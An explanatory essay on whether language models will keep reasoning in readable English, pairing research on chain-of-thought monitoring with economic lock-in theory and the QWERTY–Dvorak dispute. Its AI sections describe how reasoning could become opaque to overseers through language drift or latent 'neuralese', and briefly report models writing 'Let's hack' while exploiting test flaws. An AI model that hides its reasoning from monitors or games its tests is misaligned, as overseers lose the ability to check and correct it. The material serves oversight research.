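# Lock-in to natural language as a barrier against opaque reasoning in language models

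## Why language models reason in human language, and what might end it

Lock-in to natural language is the hypothesis that a language model that first learned from human writing will keep reasoning in readable human language, even under later training that does not require it, because switching to another medium would be too difficult. The term "lock-in" comes from the economics of standards, where it describes a convention that persists because of past adoption, even if an alternative would now work better. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example. Lock-in matters for language models because developers and safety researchers catch some misbehaviour by reading what a model writes while it works on a problem. They would lose that check if the writing became unreadable or stopped.

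### Tokens, forward passes and written steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole words and sometimes fragments. A typical vocabulary holds around 100,000 tokens. To produce one token, the model runs a forward pass, in which it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and sends them through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the previous one. The forward pass ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the whole stack again to produce the next.

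A single pass through a language model can do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel but only a little in sequence, because a step that needs an earlier result has to sit in a higher layer, and the number of layers is limited. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an overview written at the research group Aether, gives a figure of 470 sequential operations for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model with 94 layers and five dependent operations in each. That is plenty for recalling a capital city, but not for squaring a number, taking the remainder after division by some fixed number, and repeating this on the result for a thousand rounds, since each round depends on the one before.

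A model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it writes enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so a result that took every layer to compute is available from the start of the next pass. The text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. At 470 operations per pass, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens leaves room in principle for a calculation of 4.7 million operations, each depending on the one before. Later passes can also use the internal vectors of earlier ones, but information taken this way still only moves up through the layers, so it doesn't allow a longer calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point.

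*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers without writing out any steps can solve only problems in a small class called AC⁰, roughly those that constant-depth circuits of any width can solve. If the same kind of transformer can write *T* steps first, it can solve anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. One can picture it writing down the value of each gate in turn. The theorem shows that some setting of the model's weights could do this, but training may never find that setting. The proof also doesn't require the steps to be in English, since any symbols the model can read back would work.

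The gap also appears in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment with a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when it used intermediate steps and 5.2% after it was fine-tuned to answer without them. Today's models do far more in one pass, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of where the limit is now.

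### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually train a reasoning model in several stages. The first and broadest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict human text one token at a time. Because the model is trained to predict every word, a page of worked algebra teaches it some algebra and also how people write algebra, including their use of "so" and "therefore" and their habit of naming a quantity before using it. Supervised fine-tuning comes next and works the same way on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so the model again learns to reproduce wording.

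In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. For example, suppose a shop receives 17 boxes of 24 pencils, 38 of the pencils are broken, and the model must work out how many are usable. Here is how four possible attempts would fare.

| Chain of thought | Final answer | Reward |
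|---|---|---|
| Seventeen boxes of 24 make 408 pencils. Taking away the 38 broken ones leaves 370. | 370 | 1 |
| 17x24 408, -38, 370 ok | 370 | 1 |
| lantern 408 vessel vessel 38 under 370 | 370 | 1 |
| Seventeen boxes of 24 make 398 pencils. Taking away the 38 broken ones leaves 360. | 360 | 0 |

A clear explanation, a clipped note and near-gibberish all earn the same reward if they reach the right answer, while a fluent paragraph that gets the answer wrong through one multiplication error earns nothing. Training by imitation would have favored the fluent paragraph, because it differs from the example answer by only a few digits.

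So the reward does not depend on the wording, but training still reinforces the wording, because it raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, including "seventeen boxes". If a pretrained model writes plain English in 999 attempts out of 1,000, plain English gets nearly all the reinforcement. The lantern style can spread only if the model happens to produce it and it succeeds more often than English does (or in fewer tokens, where developers penalise length). RLVR favours English only because it starts from a model that already writes English.

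Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought at this stage to the model's internal activations, because training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, similarly treat the chain of thought as an intermediate representation that happens to be in words. How much this matters depends on how much of the training is of this kind. Korbak and colleagues point out that under the older recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, nearly all the pressure on a model came from data that humans had written or judged. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* estimates that pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as all later training, and infers from xAI's announcement of Grok 4 that the two were near parity for that model. Even if the habit of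 reasoning in human language survives a small amount of later training, it may not survive an amount as large as pretraining.

### Why overseers want to read the reasoning

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" (Korbak et al., July 2025) is the standard statement of the safety case. Its contributors, who wrote as individuals rather than for their employers, include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper recommends chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags signs of intent to misbehave, so that a person or another program can block or investigate the action. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. The paper gives two reasons why monitoring can work. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they often do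 so on easier ones too, though later training could remove that tendency.

Korbak and colleagues describe an "externalized reasoning property" for hard tasks, which combines two claims. The first is that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is difficult enough, which follows from the architecture. The second is that humans can, by default, understand that chain of thought, which no theorem supports. They concede that a model could in principle use tokens with entirely different meanings, and they base their confidence on a strong "natural language prior" from pretraining. Lock-in, if it exists, would keep that prior in place.

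Someone who can read a model's chain of thought may still be unable to oversee the model with it. Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow the text. Monitorability is how well someone can predict or check the model's behaviour from it; OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines it as a monitor's ability to "predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior". A legible text can still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour if it leaves something out. For this reason, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4, where coverage means that the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought can therefore get full marks for legibility even if it is rambling and mistaken, or full marks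 for coverage even if it is in a foreign language.

Emmons and colleagues used a language model to grade correct answers to hard benchmark questions from five 2025 reasoning models. For every model, average legibility was above 97% of the maximum and average coverage was above 95%. These scores are a good baseline for models before the most recent ones, though none of the models graded was trying to hide anything.

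Pressure unrelated to secrecy can lower these scores. Anwar and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reach right answers in fewer tokens. On a set of graduate-level science questions, its combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 in 200 training steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind describes the chain of thought of its commercial model Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative, but "more challenging" to monitor than those of earlier models. Lock-in to natural language would protect legibility, but a model held to English could still omit an important step.

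### Language drift and latent reasoning

A model's reasoning could leave human language in two ways. One is language drift, in which the model still writes tokens but gradually uses language less like ordinary people do. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of the ways reasoning can be hidden from a reader, lists ungrammatical compression, mixtures of human languages, jargon and invented language. The clipped pencil calculation above is a mild case of drift, and the lantern version is an extreme one.

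In latent reasoning, also called neuralese, the model carries its intermediate results forward as vectors instead of tokens. An engineer might feed the vector from the top layer back in at the bottom, or run the same layers several times before the model writes anything. The appeal is that a vector can carry far more information than a token. A token picked from 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6), roughly the size of a single number in a vector that contains thousands of them, and the written token passes on nothing else from that vector. Models can also get more sequential steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that transformers which loop through their layers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

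How much looping counts as leaving language is partly a matter of definition. The useful measure is opaque serial depth, the longest run of dependent computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets the threshold at 10,000 serial operations, which for a model the size of Qwen3-235B-A22B would be about 21 passes through its layers without writing any text in between.

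The two routes are easily confused, and the taxonomy recommends against using "neuralese" for drift. The distinction matters here because the two routes face different obstacles. Drift can happen without anyone deciding on it, as an ordinary training run reinforces one oddity after another, and any resistance comes from the model's existing habits and the reward. Latent reasoning on this scale requires engineers to choose a different design and pay for training or retraining a model to use it. People can see drift happening in the written reasoning, but a fully latent model would leave none to read. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a leading commercial model built around latent reasoning, although press reports attribute a looped design to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

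### The lock-in claim

Put as an argument, the hypothesis runs like this:

1. Pretraining on human text leaves a model with a strong habit of reasoning step by step in ordinary language.
2. RLVR reinforces what the model already writes, so a style it almost never produces almost never earns reward.
3. A different medium, whether a private dialect or a stream of vectors, would work worse than ordinary language at first, even if it would work better after enough practice.
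4. Neither the training process nor the developers will bear that early loss unless the eventual gain is large enough to repay it.
5. Therefore a model's reasoning stays in human language, even where a better medium exists.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. If some route away from English improves results at every small step, there is no early loss, and training will follow that route without anyone deciding on it. Clipped notes look like one such route, since dropping an article or two barely hurts a model's performance. Lock-in also means that English persists "even where a better medium exists". If English is the best medium a model could have, it will persist for that reason, and the keyboard comparison adds nothing. A model that still reasons in English after heavy reinforcement learning is consistent with both explanations.

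The closest existing version of the argument comes from James Chua, in *All of James Chua's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Chua was "relatively optimistic" that chains of thought would not degenerate into neuralese, partly because developers and users want to read them. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* reports his view as being that natural language is a fairly strong local optimum for models to think in. Every small change from a local optimum makes things worse, though a distant point may be better, so training that moves by small improvements tends to stay there.

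The overview gives three reasons for this. First, human writing, and the synthetic text that models now generate for training, spells out reasoning in words, and no comparable corpus exists from which a model could learn to reason in vectors. Second, retraining a model that already reasons in language might cost more than the new medium saves in use. This switching cost matters less as the model is used more, because developers pay for retraining once, while any saving per answer adds up. Third, a useful model has to produce essays, emails and code for people in any case. If its internal concepts were far from human ones, it would have to translate them, and if they were close, it would gain less from thinking in vectors.

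All of this applies mainly to latent reasoning. The overview excludes drift from its definition of neuralese and acknowledges that reinforcement learning might still push a model towards an alien dialect. The five-step argument above also covers drift, so it is broader than Chua's and easier to refute, since a single well-documented slide into unreadable text would count against it. For any model, the question is whether the difficulty of leaving human language kept its reasoning readable once later training no longer required it to be, and if not, what made leaving easy enough.

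## How a standard becomes locked in

Economists developed the theory of lock-in in the 1980s. The economic historian Paul David drew on the history of the typewriter, and the economist W. Brian Arthur used a mathematical model. They reached much the same conclusion: if a technology becomes more useful as more people use it, early choices influence later ones, and the outcome can depend on the order in which people happened to choose. Economists call this path dependence.

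Such a process can end in lock-in. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, describes lock-in as a system entering a region around a stable outcome and being unable to leave that region without an outside shock or a change in people's incentives. By this definition, a locked-in standard may be the best one available, no worse than its rivals, or one that everybody regrets.

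### David's three conditions

At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 typewriters with the QWERTY layout, and several rival layouts were about to come onto the market. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the change to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its teachers adapted to QWERTY from the start. A touch typist memorizes where the keys are, so the skill is specific to one layout. David argues that touch typing gave the typing business three features that together produce lock-in.

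Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit each other. An office that bought a typewriter with a better keyboard layout gained little if it could not hire anyone trained on it, and a typist who learned that layout needed an office that owned such a machine. Nobody coordinated these decisions, since employers bought the machines, typists decided what to learn, and schools decided what to teach. The parts of a railway also have to fit each other. Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that none of the early nineteenth-century track or rolling stock is still in use, yet the gauge survives because new wheels have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old wheels.

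Economies of scale usually means that a factory's cost per unit falls as it makes more. David applies the term to the whole typing system, which became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. Although neither offices nor typists were trying to promote a standard, each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training a little more valuable to typists, and each newly trained typist made a QWERTY machine a slightly better purchase for every office.

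The last condition is quasi-irreversibility of investment, which means that people cannot recover what they have spent, or can do so only at great expense. A typist could not convert months of practice on one layout into skill on another. An employer could have paid for retraining, but few had a reason to, because the typist might then have left for a competitor. Newer mechanisms, by contrast, let manufacturers change a machine's layout cheaply. When machines and typists did not match, manufacturers changed the machines, finding it profitable, as David puts it, "to adapt machines to the habits of men". Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines with other mechanisms began to offer QWERTY as an option.

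These conditions explain why a standard persists once it is ahead, whether or not it was a poor choice to begin with. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY was an excellent design for the machine it was made for. The conditions don't explain how a standard with a few thousand users gets ahead, which is the subject of Arthur's model.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

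Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out the first version of the model, and the well-known version followed in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time, and each of them picks A or B and keeps it. Half are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who naturally prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Both technologies have increasing returns, which here means that the payoff from choosing one rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. With the numbers that Puffert uses, and writing *a* and *b* for the earlier adopters of A and B, the payoffs are:

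| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

Suppose 70 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B. The next type S arrival would get 15 from A and 16 from B, and so picks B. Now suppose the count is 81 to 60. A type S arrival would get 16.1 from A and 16 from B, and picks A against a natural preference for B. In general, type S switches to A when

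8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, that is, when *a* − *b* > 20.

Beyond that point, every new adopter chooses A. Type R already preferred A, type S now prefers it too, and each new adoption increases A's lead. By symmetry, if B leads by more than 20, every new adopter chooses B.

Until one side has that lead, all arrivals take their natural favourite, so A's lead equals the number of type R arrivals minus the number of type S arrivals. Each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which end the walk when it reaches either one. If people who are indifferent stick with their natural favourite, the barriers are a lead of 21 for A and a lead of 21 for B. From a lead of *x*, A's chance of winning is (*x* + 21)/42. That is one half from a level start, and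 31/42, or about 74%, once A is ten ahead.

An early run of ten extra type R arrivals raises A's chances from 50% to 74%, even though tastes in the population are as evenly divided as before. In a population with 100 people of each type, if the first 21 to arrive all happen to be the same type, the other 179 all make the same choice, which is A if the 21 were type R and B if they were type S. A similar run of type S arrivals has no effect after A has locked in, because by then they choose A like everyone else.

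A standard can become locked in while market shares are still close. From a level start, the walk takes 441 adoptions on average to reach a barrier. If A won at exactly that point, it would have 231 adopters to B's 210, a share of just over 52%, but every later adopter would be certain to choose A.

Arthur defines "small events" as whatever an observer who knows all the payoffs would still not know. In this model, that is the order in which adopters arrive. Small events have a lasting effect only because returns increase with use. If the 0.1 bonus were zero, each type would keep choosing its favourite and the market would settle at an even split. If payoffs fell with use, as they do for hydroelectric power once builders have taken the best dam sites, the technology that was behind would become more attractive and catch up.

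Increasing returns also limit what a subsidy can do. When A leads by 21, a type S arrival gains only 0.1 by choosing A over B, so a small payment to users of B would lead that person to choose B. When A leads by 100, the gain is 8, and a payment below that changes nobody's choice. Arthur concludes that modest subsidies cannot bring back an excluded technology, while large ones may displace the dominant one.

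Neither outcome in this model is better for everyone, since half the population would have preferred the other. Arthur used a second set of payoffs to show that a market can also settle on the worse technology. In this version, all adopters have the same preferences. A is worth 10 at first and 0.1 more for each earlier adopter, while B is worth only 4 at first but gains 0.3 each time. After 30 adoptions, either would be worth 13, and after 90, A would be worth 19 and B would be worth 31. But the first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A, the next compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same, and B never gets its first user. Chance plays no part in this result. People are stuck with A because B is worse at the start and nobody is willing to accept the early loss.

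This result depends on nobody owning B. As Puffert reports, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that an owner could sell B below cost at first and recover the money later. On these numbers, compensating the first 20 adopters for passing up A would cost 63 in total, after which B would attract new users without help. An owner who foresaw the later payoffs would find that cheap. Arthur's adopters consider only each technology's payoff on the day they choose, and often nobody in a new market can know more than that.

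The model's result also depends on the bonus growing without limit. If the bonus stopped at 1, it could never outweigh a natural preference worth 2, and both technologies would survive. The model also assumes that payoffs depend only on past adoption, whereas people choosing a standard care about who will use it in future. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, notes that a standard attracts users when it looks likely to win, so the expectation can fulfil itself. This makes lock-in easier, since a standard may not need much of a lead if everyone believes it will have one.

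### Three sources of persistence

The phrase "switching costs" often covers several different obstacles. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes two of them. People want to stay compatible with their own past choices, which creates switching costs in the strict sense, and they want to be compatible with other users, which creates network effects. A third obstacle arises when many people would have to switch together and nobody can arrange it. These obstacles lead to different predictions about when a switch will happen.

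In a simple example, 100 offices all use an old standard, which is worth 10 to each office plus 0.1 for every other office that uses it. A new standard is worth 13, plus the same 0.1 for every other office that uses it, but an office has to retrain its staff to adopt it. The table shows the payoff to one office under different assumptions.

| Benefit per fellow user | Cost of retraining | Stay with the others | Switch alone | Switch together |
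|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| None | 4 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 19.9 | 12 | 21.9 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 19.9 | 9 | 18.9 |

**Sunk learning** is the only obstacle in the top two rows. Each office can decide independently, and it switches if the improvement is worth the retraining. That depends on how long the user expects to benefit. If a method takes 100 hours to learn and saves half an hour a week, the user needs 200 weeks to recover the time, so it is worth learning for a worker with five years left in the job but not for one with two. Newcomers have to learn one method or the other, so they will choose the better one. With no other obstacle, a switch should therefore begin with new users and spread gradually, finishing at the latest when the trained users have retired. Puffert makes the same point about old equipment, which can hold back a better design only until it wears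 out.

**Benefits from other users** lead newcomers to join the majority. A new office joining the 100 would get 20 from the old standard and 13 from the new one, before training costs, so it chooses the old standard, which therefore outlives everyone who first learned it. A switch should start slowly and then speed up. If retraining costs 1, an office gains by moving once 40 others have moved, and the rest then follow without encouragement. Until then, the new standard needs a much larger advantage, a group of users who deal mainly with each other, or a converter (a device or practice that lets users of two standards work together). A perfect converter would let an office switch alone and still get the full 21.9, because it would stay connected to the other 99.

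**Failure to coordinate** keeps the offices in the third row from switching. Each would gain 2 if they all moved together, even after paying for retraining, but an office that moves alone loses 7.9. Shalizi (1995), in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, describes the same trap for competing firms, where the one that switches pays for the change and loses the value of the common standard while its competitors do neither. This obstacle arises only when users benefit from others using the same standard, but such benefits don't always create it. If one company owned all 100 offices, it would order the change because the total would rise from 1,990 to 2,190. The benefits of common use would be just as large, but they would now be a reason to move every office at once.

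If the obstacle is a failure to coordinate, we should therefore expect a long period without movement and then an abrupt switch when a single decision-maker takes over or the users find a way to commit themselves. This can happen even if the new standard has not improved in the meantime. In the bottom row, by contrast, even a single owner would sensibly keep the old standard, because the change is not worth the retraining. The new standard would still be better for anybody starting afresh.

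In theory, separate users can sometimes escape without an owner. Suppose the offices in the third row decide one after another, and each knows all the payoffs and trusts the others to reason correctly. The first would then switch, knowing that the rest would gain by following. Farrell and Klemperer accept this argument when everyone prefers the same outcome, provided that one trusts such long chains of reasoning. The argument is weaker if some users prefer the old standard or doubt that others will follow. Klemperer also cites work by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in which users can switch too readily as well as too reluctantly.

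Britain's small coal wagons show how hard it can be to separate these obstacles. The wagons stayed in use until the mid-twentieth century, although Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons and the facilities to handle them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from these. Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of them were gone. The law also required railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to compensate the owners. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, which gave a single owner the decision and removed the rival property rights at the same time.

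## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over whether it is inferior

David wrote in 1985 that competition drove the typewriter industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", QWERTY. He repeated a wartime estimate that typists who retrained on the Dvorak Simplified Keyboard would repay the cost within ten days of finishing. August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, had patented that layout in 1936. If the estimate was right, offices passed up an enormous gain for decades, and lock-in can protect a standard against almost any rival. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and the early history of the industry, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak.

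### What the two layouts were for

The typewriter that Christopher Latham Sholes designed in the early 1870s printed each character with one of 44 metal typebars, which hung in a circle. Neighbouring bars tended to jam if the typist struck them in quick succession. Separating the bars would have made typing faster by reducing jams, although Parkinson (1972), in *The Dvorak Simplified Keyboard*, repeats the popular story that Sholes arranged the keys to slow typists down.

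The typebars hung in a circle, in a different order from the keys. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, describes a keyboard with four rows of eleven characters. Typebars from the top two rows alternated around one half of the circle, and those from the bottom two alternated around the other. E and R are next to each other on the keyboard and often follow each other in English, but the typebar of a top-row character hung between theirs. Kay concludes that QWERTY was as close to an optimal solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873.

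Later machines largely got rid of the jamming, and the layout stayed. This is good evidence that history affects which keyboard people use, but it doesn't show whether they would be better off with another one.

Dvorak began from time-and-motion study, which breaks a task into small movements to shorten them. Norman and Fisher (1981) report in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* that his layout puts 67% of typing on the home row, where the fingers rest. Their figures imply about a third for QWERTY, which also gives 57% of the work to the left hand. To prevent jams, Sholes had separated letters that often follow one another. This also happened to make QWERTY fairly quick, because typists frequently alternate hands, and they type such pairs faster than pairs that use the same hand. Dvorak therefore had less room to improve on it.

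### The retraining studies

Dvorak and several co-authors published their first results in a 1936 book. *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article by Liebowitz and Margolis in *Reason* magazine, describes the book's comparison of pupils learning Dvorak at the University of Chicago's Lab School with pupils learning QWERTY at ordinary high schools. The groups differed in age and ability, took different tests and had lessons of different lengths. Even so, the Dvorak pupils' lead seemed to shrink as training went on.

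The ten-day estimate comes from a 1944 US Navy study in which fourteen Navy typists retrained on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They initially averaged 32 words per minute on QWERTY. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an online introduction to the layout, they needed an average of 52 hours to reach their old speeds. After 83 hours they averaged 56 words per minute, a gain of 75%. A second group of 18 typists, who started at 29 words per minute, improved by 28% after extra training on QWERTY.

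By those figures, a typist who works eight hours a day and becomes 75% faster would produce an extra six hours' worth of typing each day, measured at the old speed, and so would make up for 83 hours of training in about 14 days. However, this calculation depends on the 75% figure being accurate, and it assumes that the layout caused the whole improvement.

When Liebowitz and Margolis found a copy of the report, held by an organisation of Dvorak supporters, they saw several reasons to distrust the figure. The Dvorak typists' dexterity scores were 15 points above average, yet they typed well below the Navy's standard of competence, so they probably had a lot of room to improve on any keyboard. The report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group. It also leaves out how the experimenters chose that group, who trained it, and whether its machines had been overhauled like the Dvorak ones.

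The experimenters also measured the two groups' gains differently. For the Dvorak typists, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three of those typists had scored zero on their first test after deductions for errors. There was some reason to use averages, since a zero is a poor baseline, but the experimenters used them only for the QWERTY group, which raised its measured starting speed and lowered its measured final speed. Reason's article estimates that the change at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half.

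The foreword to the Navy report dismisses two earlier experiments as not "truly fair tests". August Dvorak was a lieutenant commander in the wartime Navy and its leading expert on time-and-motion study. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the 1944 experiment. Dvorak also owned the patent and had received at least $130,000 in research funding for his earlier studies. The typists may still have improved, but the most dramatic evidence for the layout came from a badly controlled study run by the person with the most to gain from it.

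Strong ran a better test for the General Services Administration, which manages offices and supplies for the US government. In the study, *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956), ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day. They took about 100 hours to recover their old speeds, according to Wikipedia's article *Dvorak keyboard layout*. Ten QWERTY typists of matching skill then joined the experiment, and both groups practised on their own keyboards. The Dvorak group improved more slowly. Strong concluded that the retraining would never pay for itself and recommended extra QWERTY practice instead.

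Strong's study is informative because its second group received extra training on QWERTY. Typists usually get faster with any extra training, so a gain on Dvorak means little unless it is compared with the gain from the same hours on QWERTY. Two later studies had no such group, but they found retraining times similar to Strong's.

| Study | Typists retrained on Dvorak | Comparison on QWERTY |
|---|---|---|
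| US Navy, 1944 | 75% faster after 83 hours | 28% faster, on a different measure |
| General Services Administration, 1956 | Back to old speed after about 100 hours, then slower progress | Faster progress from the same level |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 2.6% faster after 104 hours | None |
| Oregon State University, 1978 | Up to 97.6% of old speed after 100 hours | None |

Strong's experiment also has limits. It involved only 20 people, and the Dvorak typists had just spent 100 hours overcoming their QWERTY habits, while the others were improving on a layout they already knew. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether an employer should retrain its current staff, but weak evidence about which layout a beginner should learn.

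### How much faster is Dvorak for an expert?

The ideal experiment would train beginners on each layout until they were experts, which takes months. Norman and Fisher instead used a computer model of a skilled typist's hand and finger movements to simulate typing the same text on several layouts. In the model, Dvorak was 5.4% faster than QWERTY, and the alphabetical layouts were between 2% and 9% slower.

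Other researchers have worked from measured typing times. In a 1975 study that Norman and Fisher describe, Kinkead weighted the times typists need for different keystroke patterns by how often each pair of letters occurs in English, then calculated the effect of moving the letters. He estimated a gain of 2.6% for Dvorak. Stu Card and Tom Moran of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center used a more general version of the method and estimated a gain of up to 11%.

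According to Kay, *The Fable of the Keys* cites three ergonomic studies in which Dvorak was ahead by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. These figures are consistent with the others, but slightly at odds with the paper's conclusion that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative", because all three favour Dvorak. A fair reading is that Dvorak is probably a few per cent faster for an expert, and that there is no good evidence for an advantage of 40% or more. Dvorak's supporters also claim that it is easier to learn and less tiring, but calculations of finger movement can't settle this.

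Practice can hide or exaggerate differences much larger than 5%. Norman and Fisher tested 12 students who typed no faster than 25 words per minute on QWERTY, two alphabetical keyboards and one with its letters in random order. In ten minutes, the students typed an average of 648 letters on QWERTY, 388 and 373 on the alphabetical keyboards, and 357 on the random one. They were supposed to be non-typists, but their slight familiarity with QWERTY helped them far more than alphabetical order did. They always used QWERTY first, but the order of the tests is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Comparing QWERTY with a new layout in this way would have mostly measured which keyboard people had seen before.

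### When would retraining pay?

Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours, that the employer pays for those hours and gets no work in return, and that the typist is then permanently faster. This is generous to Dvorak, since Strong's typists had only got back to their old speed by then. The number of weeks an employer needs to recover the cost is the hours of training divided by the extra output per week:

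weeks to repay = 100 / (speed gain × hours typed per week)

A 5% gain is in line with the ergonomic estimates, and a 40% gain is close to the Navy figures taken at face value. The Navy's Dvorak group ended at 1.75 times its starting speed and the QWERTY group at 1.28 times, a ratio of 1.37.

| Hours typed per week | Time to repay with a 5% gain | Time to repay with a 40% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67 weeks | 8 weeks |
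| 5 | 400 weeks | 50 weeks |

With a 40% gain, a full-time typist would produce an extra 12 hours' worth of work every week. A firm with 3,000 such typists would spend 300,000 hours on retraining and get 36,000 hours' worth back each week. It could also try the layout on ten people first, which would take 1,000 hours. If the gain were real, some large employer would surely have retrained its typists, and competitors would have noticed. Reason's article makes this argument about the Navy's claim, which implies that retraining would recover its cost at least 23 times in a year. Liebowitz and Margolis find it hard to believe that employers with large typing pools would turn down returns of 2,200%.

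If Dvorak makes typists only 5% faster, it is less clear whether retraining is worthwhile than critics of the QWERTY story sometimes suggest. A full-time typist who stayed for five years would repay the training nearly four times over, so an employer who was sure of the gain and sure the typist would stay would have reason to pay for it. But if the typist leaves within 67 weeks, the employer loses money and the next employer gets the benefit. Dvorak also offers nothing more if 100 hours of extra practice on QWERTY would make the typist 5% faster too. Retraining is a much safer investment if the gain is 40%. Even if QWERTY practice raised speed by 10%, Dvorak would still bring an extra nine hours' worth of work a week and repay the cost of retraining in about 11 weeks.

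Beginners have no old skill to lose and could get the extra 5% by learning Dvorak from the start, for roughly the same effort, yet they kept learning QWERTY. Before computers they had a good reason, because they had to be able to use the machines in other people's offices. Today users can change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings, but few do. *The Dvorak Keyboard* suggests that people fear both the time it takes to learn and the nuisance of switching the layout on every device they might use. Beginners face only the nuisance, which is small but may still outweigh the small gain.

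### Did better keyboards get a chance?

In the traditional story, QWERTY won because of a single typing contest, held in Cincinnati in July 1888. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorised the QWERTY keyboard, beat a man who hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Since McGurrin was supposedly the only touch typist in the world, QWERTY got the credit for his skill.

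Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests. A week after the Cincinnati contest, McGurrin won another in New York at 95.8 words per minute, but the next two typists reached 95.2 and 93.8, so others could touch-type too. In February 1889 in Brooklyn, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded. Speeds from different events are hard to compare, but newspaper readers would have known that QWERTY machines were not the only fast ones.

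QWERTY's rivals also had a chance to win buyers. Most offices buying typewriters in the 1880s and 1890s had no typists yet, so they had little existing skill to protect. Manufacturers helped place typists with businesses and could have supplied people trained on their own layouts. The makers of the Hammond and Blickensderfer machines promoted their own keyboards as ideal. The rivals all eventually sold QWERTY machines, which Reason's article takes as a sign that the other layouts had no real advantage.

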